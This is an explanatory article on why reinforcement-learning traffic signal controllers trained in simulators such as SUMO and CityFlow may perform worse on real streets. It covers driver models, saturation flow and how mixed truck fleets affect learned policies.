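# The simulation-to-reality gap in reinforcement-learning traffic signal control

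## What is a learned signal controller, and why is it trained in simulation?

A traffic signal controller is the equipment and logic that sets which streams of traffic may move at a junction and for how long. Most controllers on streets follow timings or rules written by engineers. For more than two decades, researchers have also tried to have computers learn the rules through reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. Almost all of this training takes place in a traffic simulator, so how well the controller works on a street depends a good deal on what the simulator leaves out.

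### One junction and its vocabulary

Where a north–south road crosses an east–west one, each of the four approaches may have separate lanes for turning left, going straight and turning right. A driver turning left from the north cuts across drivers coming straight from the south, so signals often give the two movements green at different times. A phase is a set of movements that get green together. The simplest full set for such an intersection has four phases: north–south straight, east–west straight, north–south left and east–west left, with right turns allowed at all times.

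Vehicles that arrive on red form a queue. The speed below which a vehicle counts as queueing is a matter of convention. *VissimRL* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests about 5 km/h, while *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.1 metres per second, which is close to a standstill. The choice matters because many learned controllers are meant to reduce queue length.

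When the light turns green, the drivers at the front take a moment to start, and then the queue discharges at a roughly steady rate, the saturation flow. Engineers begin from an ideal figure, usually 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane according to PTV Group's *HCM 2000 for Signalized Intersections*, and lower it for things like narrow lanes or heavy vehicles. At 1,900 an hour, one vehicle crosses the stop line every 1.9 seconds. No phase has green all the time, though, so what a lane can really pass is its share of the green multiplied by the saturation flow. The University of Idaho gives the formula as

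c = (g / C) × s

where c is the capacity, g the effective green time (the part of the green during which the queue actually moves), C the cycle length (the time the signal takes to go once through all its phases) and s the saturation flow. With 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, a lane passes about 633 vehicles an hour. If demand, meaning the number of drivers who want to use the lane, runs higher than that, the queue grows for as long as the excess lasts.

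Each phase change also wastes some seconds, called lost time, while the yellow and all-red clear the junction and the next queue slowly starts to move. Longer greens reduce lost time but keep the other road waiting longer. Delay and average travel time both measure how well a signal balances lost time against waiting. Delay is the additional travel time a road user experiences, according to the glossary of the National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*. Average travel time, which most RL papers report, is the mean time vehicles take from entering the road network to leaving it.

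### Ordinary ways to run the signal

*The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to deploying RL in real traffic signals, sorts existing control methods into three types. Fixed-time control runs a few preset plans, which engineers optimise from past traffic counts. Actuated control adds detectors and simple rules, such as keeping the green while vehicles are still arriving and skipping a phase when nobody is waiting for it. Adaptive control uses prediction and optimisation to re-time the signal continuously.

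Max pressure is another rule that appears in nearly every comparison. Pravin Varaiya adapted it in 2013 from a method for scheduling packets in wireless networks. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. If six cars are waiting to go north–south and four are queued on the road beyond, the pressure is two. If five are waiting to go east–west and the road beyond is empty, the pressure is five, so east–west gets the green. The rule involves no learning and needs only the queues next to the junction and the proportions of drivers who turn each way. In its mathematical model, it serves any demand that some signal timing could serve. That model uses "point queues", which take up no road space, so the guarantee weakens once a real queue backs up into the previous junction.

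### The learning problem

RL treats signal control as a long sequence of decisions. At each step, the controller gets an observation, a short list of numbers describing the junction, and takes an action. The traffic then moves on (RL researchers call this the transition), and the controller receives a reward, a single number that measures how well things went.

Observations, actions and rewards vary between studies. The review by Chen and colleagues cites a survey of 160 studies, in which queue length was the most common part of the observation (38%), followed by the current phase (11%). In 62% of the studies the controller picked the next phase and its duration, while in 32% it adjusted a repeating cycle. Queue length was also the most common reward (30%), ahead of delay (13%). In current experiments the controller usually chooses the next phase every few seconds, for example every 5 seconds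 in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2026).

It may seem odd to reward short queues when the published score is travel time. The trouble is that nobody knows a vehicle's travel time until its trip is over, many decisions later, and by then it is hard to tell which green helped. So researchers use something local and immediate as a stand-in, most simply

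r = −(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

where each q is the number of vehicles queueing in one lane. A reward of −12 is worse than one of −3.

A controller that chased only the next reward would be short-sighted, because clearing one road now can leave a worse jam a minute later. RL therefore maximises the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

in which the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the signal it shows is the policy. Many algorithms find it by estimating a Q-value for every action in every situation, which is the return to expect from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards:

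Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and s′ is the situation that follows. The estimates are uninformative at first. After each trial, the algorithm moves its old estimate slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and the discounted estimate for the new situation. Deep RL uses a neural network to represent the estimates because there are too many possible situations for a table. In a road network with many junctions, each signal commonly has its own controller, and the behaviour of neighbouring signals is part of the traffic conditions it responds to.

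### One decision, with numbers

*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why future arrivals matter. Two cars are waiting on the north–south road and one on the east–west road, but four more are about to arrive on the east–west road.

Suppose each step has 15 seconds of green, enough to clear any queue this small. The four cars arrive during the first step, and one further car arrives on the north–south road in every step. The reward is minus the number of cars still queueing at the end of the step, and γ is 0.9. The controller gives one road green in the first step and the other road green in the second.

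| Four cars arrive? | First green | Reward, step 1 | Reward, step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | North–south | −5 | −1 | −5.9 |
| Yes | East–west | −3 | 0 | −3.0 |
| No | North–south | −1 | −1 | −1.9 |
| No | East–west | −3 | 0 | −3.0 |

A rule that serves the longest visible queue picks north–south. If the four cars do come, that is clearly the worse choice, and a policy that has met this situation thousands of times, usually with a group of cars close behind, will have learned to pick east–west. The lower half of the table shows the same policy on a street where the group does not come. It still picks east–west, because it observes only two cars north–south and one car east–west, and the naive rule now beats it. The policy learned the right answer for the traffic it trained on. Xu and colleagues propose giving the controller planned routes from navigation services, so that it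 does not have to infer what traffic is coming.

### Why the practice happens in a simulator

Learning of this kind takes an enormous number of trials. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019) point out in *CityFlow* that a city produces only 1,440 samples a day if each minute counts as one sample. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how controllers cope with a change of environment, allows each method up to 300 training episodes. At the common length of one hour, 300 episodes would take twelve and a half days of nonstop traffic for a single controller. If the episodes had to be rush hours, with two per working day, the same training would take about seven months. Chang and colleagues put the speed of simulators at dozens to over a hundred times that of real traffic.

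The second reason is that a learning controller has to try actions without knowing their results. Its early choices are close to random, and at a live junction drivers would wait at unnecessary red lights while it learned. Müller and Sabatelli (2023), in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, treat safety as a basic requirement because failures could harm people.

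The third reason to train in simulation is repeatability. A simulator can give two controllers the same hour of traffic, with the same vehicles entering at the same second, so a difference in travel time comes from the controllers. On a street, the weather, the roadworks and the number of drivers change between trials, and averaging out those changes takes weeks of data.

### SUMO, VISSIM and CityFlow

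A macroscopic simulator treats traffic as a flow with a volume, a speed and a density, while a microscopic one moves each vehicle separately. It does this with a car-following model, a formula that sets each vehicle's speed from the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap to it. RL work on signals mostly uses microscopic simulators, because a controller needs a count of the vehicles standing in each lane.

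SUMO, an open-source program from the German Aerospace Center that dates from the early 2000s, is the simulator RL researchers have used most. It can represent bicycle lanes, pavements and ramps, and it can simulate buses, emergency vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as well as cars. Its simulated drivers vary somewhat at random and change lanes to overtake, but much of this detail is optional. According to the SUMO documentation, the default car is 5 metres long, keeps a gap of 2.5 metres when stationary and accelerates at up to 2.6 metres per second squared. All vehicles of the same type share the same values unless the user specifies otherwise.

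VISSIM is a commercial simulator. Several US state transport departments include it in their guidelines, and Transport for London recommends it. Chang and colleagues consider its driver behaviour more realistic than that of the open-source simulators, although their experiments test how easy it is to program and train with, not its realism. Few RL researchers use it, partly because its external control interface is complex, with 276 types of object and 4,164 attributes.

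Zhang and colleagues built the CityFlow simulator specifically for RL signal control. On a grid of 30 by 30 junctions with tens of thousands of vehicles, SUMO ran about three simulation steps per second, while CityFlow ran 72 on eight processor threads, about 25 times as many. If each step represents one second, simulating an hour of city traffic takes 50 seconds in CityFlow and about 20 minutes in SUMO.

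CityFlow gives up some of SUMO's detail. According to Chen, Carley and colleagues, it lacks SUMO's special lanes, vehicle classes and more elaborate signalling, and it cannot generate routes or vehicle types at random. Vehicles change lanes only to follow their route, never to overtake. The only randomness is in which vehicle has priority.

Leaving out detail accounts for only part of CityFlow's speed. Some of it comes from running on several threads, from optimised data structures, and from how the learning program exchanges data with the simulator. *LibSignal* (2022), which describes a software library that runs both simulators, reports that CityFlow is about ten times faster than SUMO run through its older interface, but so is SUMO run through its newer, direct one. On small networks, a researcher who picks CityFlow for speed may therefore be giving up detail for little gain.

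The lost detail seems to affect the simulated traffic more as roads get busier. Zhang and colleagues compared the average time vehicles spent in the network and found differences from SUMO of 0.07% at 100 vehicles an hour and 1.06% at 500, both light volumes. Chen, Carley and colleagues compared finer measures that a controller would observe, such as vehicles per lane, speeds and waiting times, across many driver settings and four road networks. The two simulators differed significantly on every measure, but this is weak evidence because the test checked only whether the error was above zero, and two separately written programs will rarely agree exactly. The more informative result is that the error in travel time was roughly twice as large on a congested grid as on an uncongested one. The simulators therefore agree least in the conditions where a good signal has the most to offer.

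### The standard experiment today

Recent papers use much the same set-up. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to run signals, uses CityFlow with the four phases described above. Each green lasts 15 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in every direction. Right turns are always allowed, and each run covers one hour. *ProcessLight* (2026) uses an identical set-up. Xu and colleagues also start from CityFlow as their microscopic environment.

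The traffic comes from a handful of public demand sets, with the following figures in *VLALight* (2026).

| Demand set | Junctions | Vehicles | Arrivals per 5 minutes, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 12 | 6,295 | 256–672 |
| Jinan 2 | 12 | 4,365 | 237–493 |
| Jinan 3 | 12 | 5,494 | 363–544 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 16 | 2,983 | 212–333 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 16 | 6,984 | 203–1,146 |
| New York 1 | 196 | 11,058 | 383–965 |
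| New York 2 | 196 | 16,337 | 476–1,441 |

Papers commonly call these data sets "real-world", but the driving behavior in them is simulated. *MDRC* (2026) describes the sets as giving the vehicles' start and end points, together with a fixed motion model. The CityFlow simulator determines how drivers accelerate, follow each other and clear the junction. In the New York sets, even the demand is inferred from one kind of vehicle, because the data come from taxi trips on Manhattan's Upper East Side.

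Zou and colleagues train a model on an artificial four-by-four grid and then test it on the Jinan and Hangzhou datasets without further training. On Jinan 1, average travel time is 270 seconds under their model, against 274 under max pressure and 453 under a fixed-time plan. This tests generalisation to new road layouts and demand, but not to new physics, because training and testing both run in CityFlow.

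Training may be moving towards even less detailed simulators. Xu and colleagues replace the microscopic simulator with a macroscopic one to speed up training. They say this doesn't reduce the accuracy of the traffic flows their controller needs.

### The gap, and why training widens it

The simulation-to-reality gap is the performance a policy loses when it moves from its training simulator to the road. Al Rafi and colleagues write it as

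Δ = m_real − m_sim

where m is a cost such as average travel time. If a policy averages 270 seconds in the simulator and 330 on the street, the gap is 60 seconds, and a positive number means the move did harm. Deploying the policy with no correction is direct transfer. Since few researchers have a street to experiment on, most measure the gap with a sim-to-sim test, in which a second simulator stands in for the road. Al Rafi and colleagues sort the causes by the part of the learning problem they disturb: what the controller observes, what its actions do, how traffic moves, and what the reward measures.

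The subtraction mixes two effects. Traffic may be slower on the street than in the simulator under every controller, so even the best possible policy would show a gap. Or the policy may be wrong for the street, and a different one would do better there. Only the second is a failure of learning. Al Rafi and colleagues address this by calibrating their two simulators until a policy performs almost the same in both, before introducing a difference between them.

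Training tends to make the gap worse than a random mismatch would, because, as Müller and Sabatelli warn, RL algorithms tend to exploit the error-prone parts of a model. For example, suppose each phase change causes 3 seconds of lost time in the simulator but 5 on the street. A policy that changes phase once a minute wastes 5% of its time in the simulator and about 8% on the street, while one that changes every 15 seconds wastes 20% and 33%. Quick switching also responds faster to arriving cars, so it may well perform better in the simulator. Training will then select it, even though the simulator's error is especially large for that policy.

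There is a statistical reason to expect this even when the simulator's errors have no particular direction. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, who work on robots, call it the simulation optimisation bias:

bias = E[ max Ĵ(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ) ] ≥ 0

Here θ stands for a policy's settings, J(θ) for its true expected return, Ĵ(θ) for the return estimated from a limited number of simulated worlds, and E for an average over the possible sets of simulated worlds. On average, the best score found in simulation is at least as good as the best true score. Suppose ten policies would all give 300 seconds of travel time on the street, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random, independent error with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, too high as often as too low. The policy with the best simulated score will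 show about 285 seconds on average but give 300 on the street, so the apparent 15-second gain comes entirely from choosing the best simulated score. RL compares far more than ten policies, which increases the effect, but similar policies share much of their error, which shrinks it.

The proof assumes that the real world is drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. It does not cover a single simulator with a consistent flaw, which can also underestimate performance, for example by making drivers more sluggish than real ones. A trained policy's simulated score is therefore likely, but not certain, to be too good. A fixed-time plan that engineers drew up from traffic counts, without searching inside the simulator, is not subject to the same bias, so comparing the two in that simulator tends to favor the learned controller.

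## What does a simulator miss when every vehicle and driver is alike?

In their review of the obstacles to deployment, Chen and colleagues write that most simulations for RL signal control give all cars the same size and the same free-flow speed, the speed a driver chooses when nothing is in the way. They cite a survey of 160 papers on the subject, of which three included vehicles other than private ones and one included pedestrians.

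Chen and colleagues point out that traditional traffic-flow models also treat vehicles as identical, and that simple descriptions of a junction make it easier to prove a controller optimal. But an engineer who draws up a fixed-time plan normally counts the trucks on each approach and lowers that approach's saturation flow to match. A learned policy bases its timing on how fast the simulated cars cleared the junction, and usually nobody corrects it later.

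Practice has changed a little since that count. Mixed traffic now appears in RL papers, but mostly as a second experiment after the main result. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) reports its main tests with identical vehicles, then adds an experiment with trucks, buses and motorcycles. The Sim2Signal benchmark of Al Rafi and colleagues covers only vehicles and leaves pedestrians to future work. It alters driving behaviour, but in the same way for every vehicle at once, so the fleet stays uniform. *Signal Timing for LCV Trucks on a Road Network Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanbari, 2025), a York University thesis, goes furthest towards modelling a particular fleet, with long combination trucks at 16 junctions in the Region of Peel, Ontario.

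### How a simulated driver follows the car ahead

SUMO's default car-following model is a version of one that Stefan Krauss devised in the 1990s, and CityFlow uses a modification of the same model. The idea is that a driver should always be able to stop if the car in front brakes. Say the follower drives at speed v, the leader at speed u, and both can brake at a rate b. The follower needs a reaction time τ (tau) before braking. If g is the free distance between them, beyond the small gap that drivers keep when stationary, the follower is safe as long as

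vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ g + u²/(2b)

The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop. The right side is the free distance plus the distance the leader covers while stopping. The highest v that satisfies the inequality is the safe speed.

At each step, the simulated driver takes the lowest of three speeds: the safe speed, the speed the vehicle can reach at full acceleration, and the driver's desired speed, which is the speed limit times a personal speed factor. SUMO then subtracts a random amount, whose size depends on a driver-imperfection setting between 0 and 1. By default, SUMO draws each car's speed factor from a narrow range around 1, so even its default drivers differ slightly. CityFlow has no such variation.

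The Intelligent Driver Model is the other common choice. Islam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination*, use it for their human drivers. It sets acceleration directly:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vτ + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the speed the driver wants, s the actual gap and s* the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap combines the standstill gap s₀, a time headway τ and an extra margin when the driver is approaching the car ahead at a relative speed Δv. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up smoothly towards v₀. Behind a slower car the last term grows and the driver eases off.

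### From driver settings to saturation flow

These settings fix how fast a queue clears, and the Krauss model makes the link easy to derive. In a line of cars moving at one steady speed, u equals v. The two braking terms cancel, and the inequality reduces to g = vτ for drivers who follow as closely as they safely can. Each vehicle then takes up its own length, the standstill gap and a further vτ of road. Dividing by the speed gives the time between one front bumper and the next, the discharge headway:

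h = τ + (length + gap) / v

Saturation flow in vehicles per hour is 3,600 divided by h, the time in seconds between successive vehicles. For a 5-metre car with τ of 1 second, a gap of 2.5 metres and a speed of 13.39 metres per second (about 48 km/h), h is 1.56 seconds and the flow is about 2,300 vehicles an hour.

That is well above the 1,900 an hour that engineers start from, because the formula assumes the queue has already reached full speed. Vehicles near the front cross the stop line more slowly. At 8 metres per second the same cars need 1.94 seconds each, so about 1,860 cross in an hour. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, which is more useful for comparing two sets of drivers than for predicting what a detector would count.

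Reaction time matters most. Raising the reaction time τ from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds adds half a second to every headway and cuts the flow by 24%, while lengthening the vehicle by five metres adds only 0.37 seconds. The choice of model also matters. Under the Intelligent Driver Model, drivers keep a larger gap as they approach their desired speed, and with the same settings for length, gap, τ and desired speed, the steady flow never exceeds about 1,810 vehicles an hour. Two simulators with the same driver settings can therefore differ by a fifth in the flow they predict during a green light.

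The settings in Al Rafi and colleagues' benchmark show how much simulated drivers and vehicles can differ. The nominal SUMO setting has a τ of 1.0 second, a standstill gap of 0.5 metres and cars 4.3 metres long. A second setting, called light load, has a τ of 1.5 seconds, a gap of 2.5 metres and cars 5 metres long. The top speed is 13.39 metres per second in both.

| Setting | Headway h | Flow per lane, by the formula | Capacity with 30 s green in a 90 s cycle |
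|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1.36 s | about 2,650 an hour | about 880 an hour |
| Light load | 2.06 s | about 1,750 an hour | about 580 an hour |

When 700 vehicles an hour arrive in the lane, the nominal drivers clear every queue, but with the light-load drivers and the same signal timing, the queue grows by roughly 120 vehicles over the hour.

The light-load figure is closer than the nominal one to the engineers' 1,900, although the names suggest that "nominal" is normal and "light load" is a disturbance. Al Rafi and colleagues chose the nominal values so that SUMO would reproduce CityFlow's travel times, not to match a street. Those values have cars stopping half a metre from the car ahead, which few drivers do.

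The formula also leaves out acceleration, braking and start-up delay, which are the only differences between the benchmark's light-load setting and its heavy-load, rain and snow settings. All four share the same values for τ, gap, length and top speed, so the formula gives 1,750 for each. In the snow setting, vehicles accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared, a fifth of the nominal rate, so a queue will discharge far below that maximum.

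### What a truck costs

Slower acceleration is also why trucks use more green time than their length suggests. With the default drivers, replacing a quarter of the 5-metre cars with 12-metre trucks raises the average headway from 1.56 to 1.69 seconds, because a truck's headway is 2.08 seconds. The flow falls by about 8%.

Engineers usually handle trucks with a passenger-car equivalent, the number of cars that would use the same green time. If a fraction P of the vehicles are trucks and each is worth E cars, the saturation flow is multiplied by

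1 / (1 + P(E − 1))

With P at 25% and E at 2.0, the factor is 0.8, a 20% cut. For a truck to count as two cars by headway alone, its headway would have to be 3.12 seconds, a full second more than its length accounts for. Slow acceleration is a main reason for the difference, because the vehicles behind the truck have to accelerate at its pace.

The vehicle data in Islam and colleagues can be used to separate the two effects. The first four columns below are their data. The last two are calculated from those, using the headway formula at 13.39 metres per second and assuming constant acceleration from a standstill.

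| Vehicle | Share of fleet | Length | Acceleration | Worth in cars, by length alone | Time for the rear to cross the line from a standing start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 70% | 5.0 m | 2.6 m/s² | 1.00 | 2.0 s |
| Van | 15% | 5.5 m | 2.6 m/s² | 1.02 | 2.1 s |
| Semi-trailer | 11% | 16.5 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.55 | 5.7 s |
| Pickup | 3% | 5.8 m | 2.6 m/s² | 1.04 | 2.1 s |
| Truck | 1% | 7.1 m | 1.3 m/s² | 1.10 | 3.3 s |

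A semi-trailer at the head of the queue uses nearly 6 seconds of a 15-second green before the next vehicle can cross. At the back, it delays no other vehicle during that green, although it may miss the light itself. A single passenger-car equivalent, such as 2.0, averages over these cases, which works for planning an hour of traffic but less well for deciding the next five seconds.

Islam and colleagues took the fleet shares from recordings of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, and the share of long-haul trucks on a motorway is a poor guide to the share on a city street. They also studied robot vehicles that coordinate traffic at junctions without signals, so their results do not apply to signal timing. They report that nearly all studies of mixed robot and human traffic also assume one type of vehicle.

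### Ten vehicles, two different queues

Ten cars queueing in a lane fill about 75 metres, while ten 12-metre trucks fill about 145 metres. A controller that observes the number of queueing vehicles can't distinguish the two lanes, and a queue-length reward is −10 for both. At the formula's rate, the cars need about 16 seconds of green. The trucks need about 21 seconds if only their extra length matters, and about 31 if each truck counts as two cars.

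A policy trained only on cars will have learned values based on the lane emptying in 16 seconds. On a street with trucks, several vehicles would still be there. A queue of trucks also reaches the previous junction with about half as many vehicles as a queue of cars. A policy that has learned to tolerate 30 waiting vehicles on a 250-metre road has had no training on the blockage that 30 trucks would cause.

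Training on a mixed fleet removes only part of the error. Suppose half of all ten-vehicle queues are all cars and the other half contain five trucks, each worth two cars. The all-car queues need 15.6 seconds of green and the mixed queues need 23.4. The learning algorithm gets the same observation in both cases, so its estimate settles on an average of the two, and a green of 19.5 seconds is too long for the all-car queues and too short for the mixed ones. RL researchers use the term state aliasing for situations that call for different actions but give the controller the same observation.

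A wrong saturation flow probably matters less than the size of the error implies when the controller decides again every few seconds. If vehicles remain after the first green, the controller observes them and can extend it. A fixed-time plan cannot do that, so a learned policy may well suffer less from this error than the plan it replaces. Extension is cruder in the common CityFlow set-up, where each decision lasts 15 seconds and a queue that needs 3 more seconds gets 15. The policy's estimates of future rewards are also still wrong, and they determine when switching is worth the lost time.

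When trucks are spread evenly across a junction, one corrected saturation flow can describe every approach. The correction is harder where a freight route crosses a residential street. With 40% trucks on the freight route and 2% on the residential street, ten queued vehicles take about 22 seconds to clear on the first and 16 on the second. No single setting for the simulated car fits both roads, and a controller that compares the queues by counting vehicles will keep favouring the wrong one.

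### When the free-flow speed is wrong

Free-flow speed affects a controller through travel times between junctions. A policy that has learned to coordinate with its neighbours relies on vehicles arriving at roughly the same time as they did in training. On a 500-metre road at 13.39 metres per second, the trip takes 37 seconds. A driver who prefers to go 10% slower takes 41 seconds, and one who goes 10% faster takes 34. Identical drivers who leave one junction in a tight group are still in a tight group at the next, so a green that lasts just long enough for them to pass works well in simulation. Real groups spread out, so some drivers arrive before the same green starts and others after it ends.

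Trucks make the spread worse. In a truck experiment described below, the roads are 500 metres long and the free-flow speed is 50 miles an hour. On those roads, a car starting from the stop line reaches the next junction in about 27 seconds, while a truck with the same top speed but an acceleration of 1.1 metres per second squared takes about 33. Cars behind the truck also arrive late if they cannot overtake. Vehicles in CityFlow never overtake, so adding a few trucks would probably exaggerate their effect, while leaving trucks out removes it.

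Measured delay also depends on the free-flow speed, which the study has to choose. If a vehicle spends 60 seconds on the 500-metre road and the study assumes a free-flow speed of 13.39 metres per second, the calculated delay is 23 seconds. If the driver would never have gone faster than 12 metres per second, the true delay is 18 seconds. The difference comes from how that person drives, so no signal timing can remove it, but a delay-based reward will still penalize the controller for it.

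The error partly cancels in a comparison between two controllers, but it still distorts percentages. If one controller averages 40 seconds of delay and another 30, the improvement appears to be 25%. If 10 seconds of each figure is only slow driving, the real improvement is about 33%. Al Rafi and colleagues report delay only as an absolute value because they consider a difference in delay between their two simulators not comparable. Average travel time doesn't require choosing a reference speed, which is one good reason to prefer it.

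### An experiment with trucks

Among these sources, *Coordinated Intersection Control Through Reinforcement Learning with Special Consideration of Freight Traffic* (Ma, Wang and Zhang, 2021) tests learned signals in truck traffic in the most detail. It uses SUMO to simulate an arterial road with five junctions and a grid of sixteen, all 500 metres apart. The cars are SUMO's defaults, which accelerate at 2.6 metres per second squared, while the trucks are 16.5 metres long and accelerate at 1.1. The paper tests fleets with 0%, 10%, 25% and 40% trucks at three traffic volumes, the highest with 1,300 vehicles an hour on major roads and 400 on minor ones.

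The controllers included a coordinated fixed-time plan, max pressure and several RL agents that differed only in their reward. One agent was trained to minimise waiting time. Another used back pressure, the queue difference from max pressure multiplied by an estimate of how fast vehicles discharge. The table gives average delay in seconds for 0%, 10% and 25% trucks, in that order.

| Road and volume | Max pressure | RL, waiting-time reward | RL, back-pressure reward |
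|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial, low | 20, 21, 23 | 16, 15, 19 | 13, 18, 19 |
| Arterial, medium | 32, 42, 42 | 34, 41, 47 | 23, 31, 35 |
| Arterial, high | 72, 125, 122 | 80, 109, 120 | 46, 91, 113 |
| Grid, low | 48, 53, 60 | 40, 46, 36 | 37, 47, 51 |
| Grid, medium | 57, 75, 109 | 69, 90, 90 | 50, 75, 86 |
| Grid, high | 168, 186, 207 | 141, 143, 178 | 99, 121, 165 |

Trucks almost always raise delay, especially on busy roads. With 10% trucks at high volume on the arterial, delay under the best learned controller almost doubles, from 46 to 91 seconds. Part of the increase is extra load, because trucks replaced cars one for one. If a truck counts as two cars, 1,300 vehicles with 25% trucks are equivalent to 1,625 cars.

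The advantage of learning depends on the reward and on the share of trucks. On the busy arterial, the back-pressure agent has 36% less delay than max pressure when all vehicles are cars, 28% less with 10% trucks, and 7% less with 25%. The waiting-time agent is 12% worse than max pressure with cars only, 13% better with 10% trucks, and nearly level with 25%. Testing only the back-pressure agent on cars would have shown an advantage five times as large as on a street with 25% trucks. One plausible explanation is that trucks push the road towards its capacity, where there is little for any controller to improve. At 40% trucks, delay on the busy arterial is 239 seconds under max pressure and 209 under the back-pressure agent, so learning still helps, but both delays are long.

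The individual figures in the table are less reliable than they look. In the quiet grid, the waiting-time agent has a delay of 36 seconds with 25% trucks and 40 seconds with none, although adding trucks should not reduce delay. Max pressure on the busy arterial also does slightly better with 25% trucks than with 10%. The tables give averages without any measure of spread, and Ma and colleagues note that repeated runs of the pressure rules differ a good deal at high volume. They later revised a number of the grid figures, by up to 17 seconds in the cells shown here, but the learned controllers' lead on the busy grid still shrinks in the revised figures. The text also describes the 25% case as 975 trucks and 325 cars an hour. These two numbers are almost certainly swapped, since the delays at 25% are well below those at 40%.

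The more serious limit for the simulation-to-reality gap is that Ma and colleagues appear to have trained agents on each fleet, since they discuss how trucks affect the time training takes to converge. Their results therefore show how well a controller can manage trucks it has trained with, not how much performance it would lose if it were trained on cars and then tested on trucks. They also gave the major and minor roads the same share of trucks, which is the easy case described above.

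According to Chen and colleagues, Tan, Sharma and Sarkar (2020) trained their controller with random noise added to the queue lengths it observed, then tested it in simulations where trucks inflated the vehicle count. Random noise only roughly approximates that error, because noise can raise or lower a reading, while a truck that registers as two cars always raises it.

Mistaking a long truck for two cars may even help, because the detector is in effect applying a passenger-car equivalent of 2, and the lane gets the longer green it needs. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of SURTRAC, an adaptive signal system used on real streets, accepted overestimated queues because the extra green provided a buffer. They also cite a finding that moderate overestimation significantly improves adaptive control. On a road with many trucks, the perfect vehicle count that a simulator supplies could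 be a worse input than the detector's overestimate.

### Building the vehicle type into the controller

A designer can put the missing information into what the controller observes, into its reward, or into the pressure calculation. These are not interchangeable.

Mundane and colleagues changed the reward. Their controller earns the average momentum of the vehicles near the junction,

R = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_Mv_M) / M

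where m is a vehicle's mass, v its speed and M the number of vehicles. In the mixed experiment half the vehicles were cars, 20% trucks, 15% buses and 15% motorcycles, with masses of 1,500, 8,000, 12,000 and 200 kilograms. Measured against a car, a truck counts 5.3 times, a bus 8 times and a motorcycle about an eighth. Stopping something heavy costs the most reward, which suits the aim of cutting emissions.

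The momentum agent passed 519 vehicles (spread ±108) through a single junction per episode, against 455 (±61) for the best of the other learned agents and 348 for max pressure. Its lead of 64 vehicles over that agent is smaller than its own spread, and Mundane and colleagues say the result comes from a single training run with one random seed. The experiment also didn't test an agent with a plain speed reward in the mixed traffic, so it can't show whether including vehicle mass in the reward helped or whether rewarding speed was enough.

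The comparison with the all-car experiment is more telling. There the same design passed 664 vehicles with a spread of only ±4, and the two best rival agents came within ten vehicles of it. Mixed traffic lowered throughput by about a fifth and made the result far less predictable. Max pressure passed 348 vehicles in both experiments, so the learned controller's lead over it fell from 91% to 49%. (That baseline looks weak for a single junction, and the lead is probably too large in both cases.)

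The controller in this study observes the current phase, whether the minimum green has passed, and the density and queue in each lane, but not vehicle type. The reward can penalize stopping trucks more heavily on average, but the controller cannot hold a green for a truck it cannot identify. A reward that depends on vehicle type therefore needs observations that include it, such as separate counts by class. Collecting them requires equipment that can tell a truck from a car, and Mundane and colleagues note that an earlier scheme for cutting emissions assumed computer vision for this purpose.

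Occupancy, the share of time that something covers a detector, may be a simpler alternative to classifying vehicles. It rises with vehicle length, so it carries some of the same information. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a controller with occupancy and speed data did almost as well as one with exact vehicle positions. But they also cite one in which coarser observations made a controller worse at handling sudden shifts in traffic flow.

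The unit used to count a queue can change which road has the higher pressure. Suppose ten cars wait on one road and ten trucks on the other, the roads beyond are empty, and a truck needs twice a car's green time. Many versions of pressure multiply the queue by the rate at which it discharges. If we count vehicles, the cars score 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 and the trucks 10 × 0.32 = 3.2, so the cars get the green. If we count car equivalents, the trucks become 20 units that discharge at 0.64 a second and score 12.8, so the trucks get it. Both calculations are consistent, though neither accounts for how many people each vehicle carries. The first clears the most vehicles per second of green, and the second clears the most road space, which matters when a queue could back up into the junction behind it.

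Ma and colleagues counted a truck as two cars in the queue. They later suspected that a conversion factor may not work well and that a controller needs more of a truck's characteristics. Their estimate of discharge shows one reason. It uses the Greenshields model, a standard formula in which flow rises with density and then falls to zero when the lane is jammed. A lane holds about 133 stationary cars per kilometre, but only about 53 of their 16.5-metre trucks. If the formula uses the cars' jam density, it predicts 96% of the maximum flow for a solid line of stationary trucks. Counting each truck as two cars lowers this to 66%, but the true flow is zero.

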